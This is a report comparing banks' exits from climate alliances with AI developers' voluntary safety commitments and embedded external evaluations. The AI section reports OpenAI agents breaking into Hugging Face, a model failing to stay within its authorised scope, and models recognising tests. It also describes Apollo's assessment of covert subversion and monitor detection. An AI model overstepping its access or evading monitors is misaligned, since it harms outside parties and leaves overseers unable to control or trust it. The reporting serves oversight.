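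Leaving an alliance doesn't always end the legal pressure. Paxton closed his reviews of four banks after they left the NZBA, but Vanguard had been out of NZAM for almost two years when the states sued it. A company can't undo its past membership, so it has a reason to leave before anyone starts investigating. BlackRock has also left NZAM. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that it has since won back the Republican leaders of Texas, who once blacklisted it, while investing in data centres and gas plants there. Yet it was still a defendant in the states' lawsuit.

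Most of the large exits came before Kernodle's first ruling in August 2025, so the ruling can't have caused them. The lawsuit itself is a more likely cause, because six of the largest US banks left the NZBA within about six weeks of its filing. But the states filed it three weeks after Trump's election, and the House committee sent its letters about NZAM that December, so we can't tell from the timing whether the lawsuit, the election or the letters mattered most.

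## Statistical studies of joining and leaving

Economists have compared lending by banks inside and outside the NZBA and checked how share prices moved when banks joined or left. Their results help show whether membership changed what banks did and whether leaving hurt them, which exit statements leave unclear. Nearly all of this work is about banks, because regulators keep detailed records of their loans.

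### European credit records

The most detailed study, *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024), uses confidential European Central Bank (ECB) records on nearly every euro-area firm that owes a bank more than €25,000. It covers 331 banking groups from 2018 to 2023. Only 34 joined the NZBA, but they accounted for more than 60 percent of bank lending in Europe.

Before they joined, member banks were larger than other banks and lent a greater share to mining. In 2018 their assets averaged €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for other banks. Mining, including oil, gas and coal, made up 1.39 percent of their worldwide lending, compared with 0.47 percent at the others. King and Lenox similarly found that members of Responsible Care polluted more than their peers. Size probably explains part of the pattern in banking, since very large banks are more likely both to have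 oil companies as clients and to face public demands to join.

Comparing members' lending before and after they joined can also mislead. Suppose that after a bank joins, its lending to the sectors it has targeted for emissions cuts falls from €100 million to €80 million, while its other lending falls from €100 million to €92 million. Lending to the targeted sectors has fallen by 20 percent, or by 13 percent relative to the bank's other lending. But if a bank outside the alliance made the same two cuts, the member would probably have made them anyway, perhaps because steelmakers wanted fewer loans. Economists therefore subtract the non-member's change from the member's and treat the difference as the effect of joining, which in this example is zero.

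The estimated falls of 20 and 13 percent for NZBA members come from the ECB version of *Business as usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez), which uses data to 2022. Its abstract reports that lenders reduced credit in the sectors they had targeted. The later version, for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that they did not reduce the supply of credit to those sectors. In both versions, the difference between members and non-members was close to zero. The statements differ because the ECB version first reports the fall at member banks and then shows that other banks had the same fall, whereas the NBER version concentrates on the comparison. A bank's own progress report would normally show only the fall in its own lending, without comparing it with other banks.

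The strictest test compares loans from members and non-members to the same firm in the same year, so a drop in the firm's demand for credit should affect both. The table gives one main estimate for each outcome in the NBER version, converted from logarithms to percentages. The 95 percent interval is the range of effects compatible with the data by the usual statistical standard.

| Outcome after the bank joins | Estimated change | 95 percent interval |
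|---|---|---|
| Lending to firms in targeted sectors | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.2% |
| Lending to euro-area mining firms | −0.9% | −12.5% to +12.2% |
| Lending to mining worldwide | +17.2% | −4.0% to +43.0% |
| Project finance for renewable power | +8.6% | −27.2% to +62.2% |
| Verified emissions of borrowers | −1.0% | −7.2% to +5.6% |

Sastry and colleagues conclude that their estimates rule out even moderate-sized effects. This holds for lending to targeted sectors, where a cut of more than 2.7 percent is unlikely. Members were also about 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to a new firm in those sectors, and they didn't charge such firms higher interest rates.

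The other results are less precise. Sastry and colleagues measured renewables finance by searching the names of power projects for words such as "solar" and "wind" in several languages. They found €36 billion of renewables loans in 2023, out of €56 billion for power projects. But the comparison of loan amounts included only 98 banks, and members could have raised their renewables lending by half without the study detecting it. The emissions result covers 844 firms in the EU's carbon market and does not rule out a 7 percent cut, which would be respectable for an alliance's first few years.

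Firms were no more likely to obtain a target validated by the SBTi after their main bank joined the NZBA. But the test covers about 1.4 million firms, most of them presumably too small for a bank to press about the climate, and only roughly 2 in 10,000 had such a target in 2023. For coal, oil and gas firms, the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 28 in 10,000, many times the average rate, so the study can't rule out that member banks persuaded a few of the clients that matter most.

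Joining may also have improved banks' ratings for environmental, social and governance performance. Members' ratings from the company MSCI rose by about 0.6 of a notch, where one notch is the step from AA to AAA. This estimate has the same weakness as the estimated 20 percent fall in lending, because it only compares members before and after the alliance began. If MSCI was raising its ratings of banks in general, joining may have had little to do with the rise.

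The study assumes that the alliance did not affect non-members. If the NZBA made all banks more cautious about coal, comparing members with non-members would miss that effect. The study also ends in 2023, when most members had belonged for about two years and their first targets ran to 2030, so a bank could have planned to make most of its cuts later.

Even so, if membership had hardly changed lending by 2023, it can't have cost members much business by then. That weakens the argument that banks left because the rules had already become too expensive, at least for euro-area banks. Banks may still have left because of what they expected the rules to cost by 2030, and the lending result covers none of the US banks that left first.

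### Loans to large companies

*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) examines syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to large borrowers. The 59 banking groups in its sample made nearly 40 percent of such loans worldwide from 2015 to 2022. The paper mainly covers three commitments older than the NZBA: the UN's principles for responsible investment, its Principles for Responsible Banking, and a set of recommendations on disclosing climate risk.

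They assigned each loan the emissions of the borrower's industry in its country. On average, the banks reduced their lending to high-emission industries, but those that had signed a commitment did not reduce it significantly more than the rest. The few differences that appeared were temporary or disappeared in further tests. Signatories also did not reliably shorten their loans to these industries, which would have been a less visible way to reduce their exposure.

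These industry averages would miss the progress if a bank stopped lending to a dirty steelmaker and lent to a cleaner one in the same country. Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró looked at individual firms instead, in *Carbon emissions and the bank lending channel* (2026). According to Hale and colleagues, an earlier version of their paper found that banks with climate commitments moved loans from firms with high direct emissions to firms with low ones. The high-emission firms then invested less, but they didn't become more efficient in their emissions.

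The studies' results may differ because they measure different things. Syndicated loans make up less than 15 percent of the portfolios that Sastry and colleagues examined, so banks could have changed their lending to large companies without changing the total much. Companies' emissions figures are also often reported voluntarily or estimated, and results can depend on which figures a researcher uses. Kacperczyk and Peydró still describe the effect of climate policies and commitments on lending as "largely unresolved". The studies provide no evidence that shifting loans made the dirtiest borrowers cleaner.

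### A survey with a more favourable result

*Walking the Talk* (Bernad, De Haas and Rud, 2025) found that banks with climate commitments behaved differently from banks without them. The study used interviews with 644 chief executives and heads of credit at 335 banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries, mostly in eastern Europe, Central Asia and North Africa, and matched the banks to 4,719 firms that borrowed from them.

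A bank counted as a signatory if it had joined the UN principles, the disclosure recommendations or the SBTi. About 29 percent of the banks qualified. The NZBA was not one of the three initiatives, and most signatories had joined schemes with weaker requirements than the NZBA's.

Bernad and colleagues built two indices from the interviews. One measures how a bank manages climate issues, for instance whether its environmental manager reports directly to the chief executive and whether it analyses climate risks. The other covers lending, including experience with energy-efficiency loans and how often the bank rejects applicants on environmental or social grounds. After adjusting for size, foreign ownership, culture and financial performance, signatories scored 0.83 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the banks' scores vary) higher than non-signatories on management and 0.47 higher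 on lending.

Firms that borrowed from signatories were also more likely to have made a green investment, such as better heating or more efficient machinery, in the previous three years. The difference was 4.2 percentage points after controls, against an already high base of 87.1 percent.

The survey can't show that signing changed either the banks or their clients. The firms answered in 2018 and 2019, and the banks in 2020 and 2021. Bank sign-ups peaked in 2019, so many of the firms' investments probably came before their bank signed anything. Bernad and colleagues don't claim a causal effect. They suggest that greener banks may choose greener clients, that banks may influence their clients, or both.

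A further test supports the idea of matching, in which firms and banks with similar interests find one another. Bernad and colleagues used maps of bank branches to list the banks each firm could have used within five kilometres. A firm had about a 10 percent chance of borrowing from any particular nearby bank, and firms with green investments were 2.3 percentage points more likely than other firms to borrow from a nearby signatory. The test doesn't show whether a firm would have invested less with another lender.

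Bernad and colleagues see their results as evidence against greenwashing, which usually means claiming to be greener than one is. On that definition, a signatory with a climate manager and a risk policy is not simply pretending. But a bank may have had both before it signed. The survey compares signatories with other banks, whereas the ECB study measures whether signatories changed after joining, so both results could be right. The kinds of bank that join also differ. In Europe the NZBA attracted banks with more mining loans, while the survey's signatories already report greener practices.

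Once Bernad and colleagues controlled for whether a bank had signed, its scores for green management and lending generally did not predict whether its borrowers made green investments. They suggest that one can learn more about a bank from a formal commitment, with its outside reporting, than from its internal practices. Signing may instead be a marker for something the survey did not measure, such as having more prosperous clients. Either way, it is hard to argue that the green practices themselves produced the investments.

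### Share prices when banks joined and left

An event study estimates how investors judged a piece of news by comparing the change in a company's share price with the change expected from the wider market's movement. Suppose a bank's shares usually rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. On the day the bank joins an alliance, the market rises 0.5 percent, so the bank's shares should rise 0.6 percent, but they fall 1.4 percent. The difference, called the abnormal return, is −2 percent. For a bank worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $1 billion relative to its expected value.

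A single bank's shares can fall for many reasons, so researchers average over many banks. In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found that founding members' shares fell by about 2 percent on average when the banks joined. Neither later signings nor exits had a significant effect. They infer that investors first saw the commitment as credible but costly, then took it less seriously as the alliance weakened.

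This is hard to reconcile with the lending results. If membership barely changed lending, investors in April 2021 were expecting costs that hadn't appeared by 2023. They may have overestimated how strictly the alliance would treat its members, or they may have been looking ahead to 2030. The estimate is also less reliable than one based on 43 banks that joined at different times, because the founders all joined at once. Any other news that hurt large international banks at the time would have affected many of them together, and averaging wouldn't remove that effect.

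Hartanto and colleagues studied only the exits, from December 2024 to August 2025, in a sample of 102 listed banks. On average, the shares of banks that left neither rose nor fell significantly. US leavers tended to do better than others, which fits the idea that investors welcomed an escape from political and legal pressure. On several exit dates, the shares of banks still in the alliance fell.

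The falls among remaining members match the ten-firm illustration, in which each departure makes membership worth less to the others. Hartanto and colleagues similarly conclude that investors came to see staying as costly once the alliance began to lose credibility. Investors may also have expected the remaining banks to attract more attention from US politicians. A loss of credibility would make membership less useful everywhere, while political attention should mostly hurt banks with US business.

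Coincidence is a third possibility. After January 2025 most of the large banks in the alliance were outside North America, so bad news for European or Asian banks on an exit date could look like a reaction to the exit. Also, with a 5 percent threshold, a researcher who tests 20 dates on which nothing relevant happened should expect about one significant result by chance.

Finding no significant effect of leaving is also limited evidence, because event studies can miss large sums. Suppose bank shares typically move by 1.5 percent a day for unrelated reasons. Averaging six banks that leave on separate days reduces this noise to about 0.6 percent, so the average abnormal return would have to reach roughly 1.2 percent before a researcher could be confident it was real. For a bank worth $50 billion, that is $600 million. The $10 million investigation in the earlier legal example would cost 0.02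 percent of the bank's value, far too little to detect. Event studies can therefore show that investors didn't see leaving as a disaster or a windfall, but not whether it saved a bank enough in legal fees to be worthwhile.

### Conduct after exit

Most companies that left kept their most distant target. Before the Net Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) closed, all the exiting banks except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping their net-zero pledges, although the pledges had little in common, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo banks risk zombie net zero targets*. HSBC, Barclays and UBS had also left by then. India CSR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Political Pressure Materialises in Weakening of Net Zero* (2025) also reports that departed banks said they were maintaining their 2050 commitments.

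Peyton (2025), in *Green Hushing in the Financial Sector*, argues that the US exits may not be a retreat from climate goals, even if they look like one. Green hushing means continuing climate work while saying less about it in public. A bank under investigation in Texas has an obvious reason to do that, and the insurers that published new targets after leaving their own alliance show that leaving doesn't necessarily mean abandoning climate goals.

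Several North American banks, though, went quiet and also dropped their sector targets or their bans on financing coal and Arctic projects. Those targets and bans can stop a loan this year. A bank can easily leave a 2050 pledge in place, because nobody can show for decades that the bank has missed it.

It is harder to establish whether the banks that left then lent more to fossil fuel companies. The ECB study ends in 2023 and Hale and colleagues' data in 2022, before any large US bank had left. A rise in total fossil fuel lending after 2024 wouldn't answer the question either, because the change of government in Washington made such projects more attractive to every lender. A better test would repeat the ECB comparison for banks that left and banks that stayed, using their loans to the same oil and gas companies before and after December 2024.

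Banks that stayed did not necessarily do much more than those that left. In October 2025 the TPI Centre assessed banks' climate policies on 77 indicators. Its *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reports that no bank had committed to ending all its activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. Sixty-one percent of the banks had no policy to give high-emitting clients an incentive to change.

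LSE's *Banks and low carbon transition* reports that banks may earn only 15 to 30 percent of their revenues from the activities for which they set emissions targets. It also suggests that banks are reluctant to disrupt relationships with high-emitting clients. Both points help explain why joining had so little effect on lending, and they make it harder to treat the banks that stayed as a standard that the banks that left failed to meet.

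### Penalties for missed or dropped targets

A climate target can discipline a company only if someone notices and acts when the company misses it. The schemes themselves do little about missed targets. Sastry and colleagues found it unclear whether the NZBA had any sanction for a bank that missed its target, although the alliance could remove one that failed to report. Among the initiatives in the bank survey, the SBTi and the investment principles delist companies after two years of non-compliance, and the banking principles do so after two violations. The disclosure recommendations had no time limit.

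A company that leaves may also lose customers. Mazet-Sonilhac, in *Banks under pressure between activism and climate retreat*, reports that campaigns by non-governmental organisations move deposits away from less sustainable banks, and that this pressure can offset a retreat by the banks' leaders. But if campaigners object mainly to a bank's fossil fuel loans, leaving an alliance leads to further lost deposits only when it draws their attention. Savers can also move an account more easily than a large company can replace its main bank.

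Share prices show no sign of a penalty for leaving the NZBA, but leaving an alliance is different from missing a target. Members' first targets could run to 2030, so few banks can have been caught missing one before the alliance closed. Investors who didn't react to an exit in 2025 might still react if a bank admits in 2031 that its financed emissions are twice what it promised. They might also excuse the bank if they think all the others missed their targets too.

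Companies can reduce the risk by promising less. In his 2024 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote that the bank would use the word "commitment" much more reservedly and would distinguish binding commitments from aspirations. Companies can also drop a target they have already set. A bank that drops its 2030 target in 2025 never has to report missing it. If investors and customers react less to a dropped target than to a missed one, companies that are behind have a reason to drop theirs well before the deadline.

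### What leaving cost, and what the climate lost

The large US banks seem to have lost little by leaving. Their share prices weren't hurt, and Texas ended its reviews of four of them. They may have lost some depositors, some standing with environmentally minded investors, or part of the higher rating members had, but nobody has tied such a loss to an exit. By 2025, staying may have been more expensive than leaving, if the departures did cause the falls in remaining members' share prices.

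How much the exits hurt the climate depends on what membership had achieved. The credit records suggest that, in the euro area up to 2023, membership had moved lending away from the targeted sectors by a few percent at most, if at all. If the same was true of the US and Canadian banks, which held 12 percent of global banking assets according to ABN AMRO, their exits did little to raise emissions immediately. That is a large assumption, because the ECB study didn't cover these banks and some of them had specific bans that they later dropped.

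A bank's specific financing bans may matter more than its membership of an alliance. Bernad and colleagues cite Daniel Green and Boris Vallée, who found that banks' own policies of ending coal finance can reduce carbon emissions. But another study, which Sastry and colleagues cite, found that banks had not retreated from companies engaged in mountaintop coal mining. Tightening a general framework has a poorer record. Research by Tobias Berg and co-authors, which Bernad and colleagues also cite, found that stricter Equator Principles, a set of voluntary rules for financing large projects, failed to shift finance away from polluting ones. A bank that left the NZBA but kept a firm coal policy may therefore have done less damage than one that stayed but never had such a policy.

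The exits also had effects that loan records don't measure. IEEFA's *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency banks* accepts that some leavers may have been only superficially committed, but argues that alliances gain influence through their size and that large departures could lead other institutions to give climate goals a lower priority. Members had also agreed to set targets on a common timetable and report on them every year, which let outsiders see when a bank had fallen behind. This reporting would have been most useful around 2030, when the first targets were due, but the alliance closed more than four years before then.

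## What AI developers have done under voluntary commitments

AI developers write most of their safety commitments themselves. A bank that disliked the NZBA's rules had to leave or persuade other members to change them, but a developer can rewrite its own safety framework, so it has little reason to withdraw. More often, developers have refused to sign a commitment, relaxed a policy, or agreed to narrower terms than they first promised. They have also sometimes kept commitments even when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

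### Safety frameworks

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires extra safeguards as its models reach set thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

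Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic first published the policy. A promise to pause is easy to keep while no model is near the threshold, and much harder once models approach it. In Version 3.0, Anthropic also relaxed what it promised to do but agreed to disclose more through published risk reports. The SBTi made a similar exchange in Version 2.0 of its standard.

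The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last.

Under both policies, a developer can lower its own standard in response to a rival's carelessness. AI developers could weaken their safeguards one after another, much as firms left one by one in the ten-firm illustration, but without having to withdraw from anything.

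In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported. Shelving a release costs revenue, so it is better evidence of commitment than signing a pledge.

However, OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. It also had legal reasons to be careful. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

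### Signatures and scores

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more signed later. By December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline by ten months. The SBTi would have marked their commitments as removed, but nobody is responsible for delisting companies that break the Seoul commitments.

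Two developers objected to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Signing is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, which applies to them whether they sign or not.

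*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

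A score based on public disclosures can't show whether a company has no security or is keeping its security measures secret, which companies often have good reason to do. Only someone with access to the company could tell.

### The pledges of 12 September

Before 2026, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is insufficient. A model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, and the risk depends heavily on whether the developer monitors all of that use. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

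After the attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reports. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They didn't have time to read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

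On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the developer followed its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also thought that voluntary standards among developers would work better if evaluators could verify them.

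*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed, without waiting for others, to giving evaluators desks and access badges. The evaluators could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control, along with what access they had been refused. Anthropic kept the right to redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but it could not redact findings merely for being unfavourable.

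Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within hours that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too. Musk also said he supported the plan.

Developers may have matched the pledge partly to compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei returned to Anthropic's strategy of getting rivals to copy good practices. He asks recruits who join because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies, he says, then "become much more interested" in the practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name the practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Ough suggests a different motive, that inviting inspectors in might keep legislators away. Recruits and legislators would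 both reward a company as soon as it announced a pledge, well before they could see whether it had kept the terms.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors given a million documents get as little done as auditors given none. He said they mainly need access to people, but he worried that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

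These two concerns conflict, since evaluators who speak freely with staff for years will learn more but will also become friends with more of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the governance research group GovAI nine days after the pledges, favors long-term access. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate problems.

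### The White House Accord and the talks over publication

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit. CNBC (2026) reports that the one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it does not specify how the reviews should work.

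Meta and xAI signed the Accord, although Meta had refused the EU code and xAI had accepted only part of it. Downs and colleagues' work on depth would predict this, because a company can meet the Accord's terms with a short contract on a narrow question. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of which developers would accept a demanding check.

The difficult terms were left for private talks. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

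The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but they can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risks. A restriction on working for two developers would also be hard on small organisations. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it might have to choose between developers if the restriction applied to whole organisations.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

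One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Even so, a right to approve a new firm's reports is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control", the phrase Amodei had used a month earlier. OpenAI's stated position is closer to its own promise of "editorial independence", but much can depend on redaction. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

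Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research adjusted the tone and emphasis of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redactions were influenced by worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A contract that guarantees editorial control can't remove this pressure while developers choose which evaluators to invite back.

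That month OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

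The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts. An employee could have broken a rule on confidential information by talking to an evaluator, in which case both accounts would be partly true. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

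OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as promising them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). OpenAI also set out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

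Apollo has the broadest question, whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Its team will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.

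Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares the September promises with the two agreements that have the most detailed public terms. The promises combine Altman's pledge of employee-like access with the fuller terms that Amodei and Anthropic described. The Apollo terms come from Mowshowitz and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Most of the Transluce terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

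| Term | Promised in September | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems | Access like an employee's | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Staff | Direct conversations with employees | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
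| Publication | No editorial control, apart from redaction of sensitive material | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

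"Employee-like" is a loose phrase, since employees at a secretive company can't see everything either. But Transluce, which signed one of the agreements and hopes for a bigger one in 2027, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is stronger evidence than a critic's opinion, because Transluce has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

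OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The agreements contain some real protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive its findings unredacted. Transluce can also ask for more access, and if OpenAI refuses, Transluce will publish what it asked for and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes the right to publicly explain the limits on its work as essential.

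Suppose, for example, that an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and that this limited its conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

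The restriction on Transluce's results may matter most. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will see results only for released models. Apollo's assessment covers internal use, so its public reports should partly make up for this.

Mowshowitz considers it plausible that the four agreements satisfy the Accord, which OpenAI cites in its post. He notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. That pledge is stricter, so the agreements can fall short of it even if they satisfy the Accord. OpenAI could still keep the pledge, since it describes the agreements as a first phase, but assessments of six weeks and four months are far from the continuous ones GovAI recommended.

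### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. This was six days after Amodei's pledge and about two months before OpenAI announced its four evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", which would let them watch models develop in training, follow decisions about the models' use and speak directly to staff. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended.

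This description matches the September pledge better than OpenAI's agreements do, but it describes a plan. Anthropic wrote that many details were "still being worked out", and Reuters reported in October that these included what evaluators could access and how they would report findings. Anthropic had made a commitment and chosen its checker, while OpenAI had signed terms that people could read and criticise. OpenAI may look worse than a company that has published fewer details because it has been open about its limits.

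It is also unclear whether Anthropic would treat Faculty as a new firm, in which case Anthropic could approve its reports. Accenture says Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI developers, but does not name the developers.

Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. In the long term, Anthropic says, funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

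On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers published minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. An ordinary fee like Faculty's would not break the condition on payment. It is harder to judge whether the deal meets the condition on other business, because Accenture helps companies adopt AI and plans to evaluate other developers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic could appoint evaluators with fewer commercial ties.

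Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need more than financial independence, because publishing an unfavourable report may lose them future work. An unpaid nonprofit can similarly lose its access.

### Exits, refusals and narrower terms

None of these events is an exit, although Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge had much the same effect as leaving an alliance over one rule. The table leaves out OpenAI's dismissals because the facts are in dispute.

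| Event | Classification | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Relaxation | It put more weight on published risk reports |
| OpenAI allows itself to respond to rivals' weaker safeguards, April 2025 | Relaxation | The clause only permits a change |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Commitment kept | OpenAI judged its own model and had legal reasons for caution |
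| Seoul signatories publish no framework | Commitment missed | Some may be late rather than unwilling |
| Meta rejects the EU code, July 2025 | Refusal | The AI Act still applies to it |
| xAI signs one chapter of the EU code, July 2025 | Partial refusal | It accepted the chapter on safety |
| OpenAI signs four assessors, November 2026 | Narrower terms than Altman's pledge; Accord plausibly kept | OpenAI calls it a first phase |
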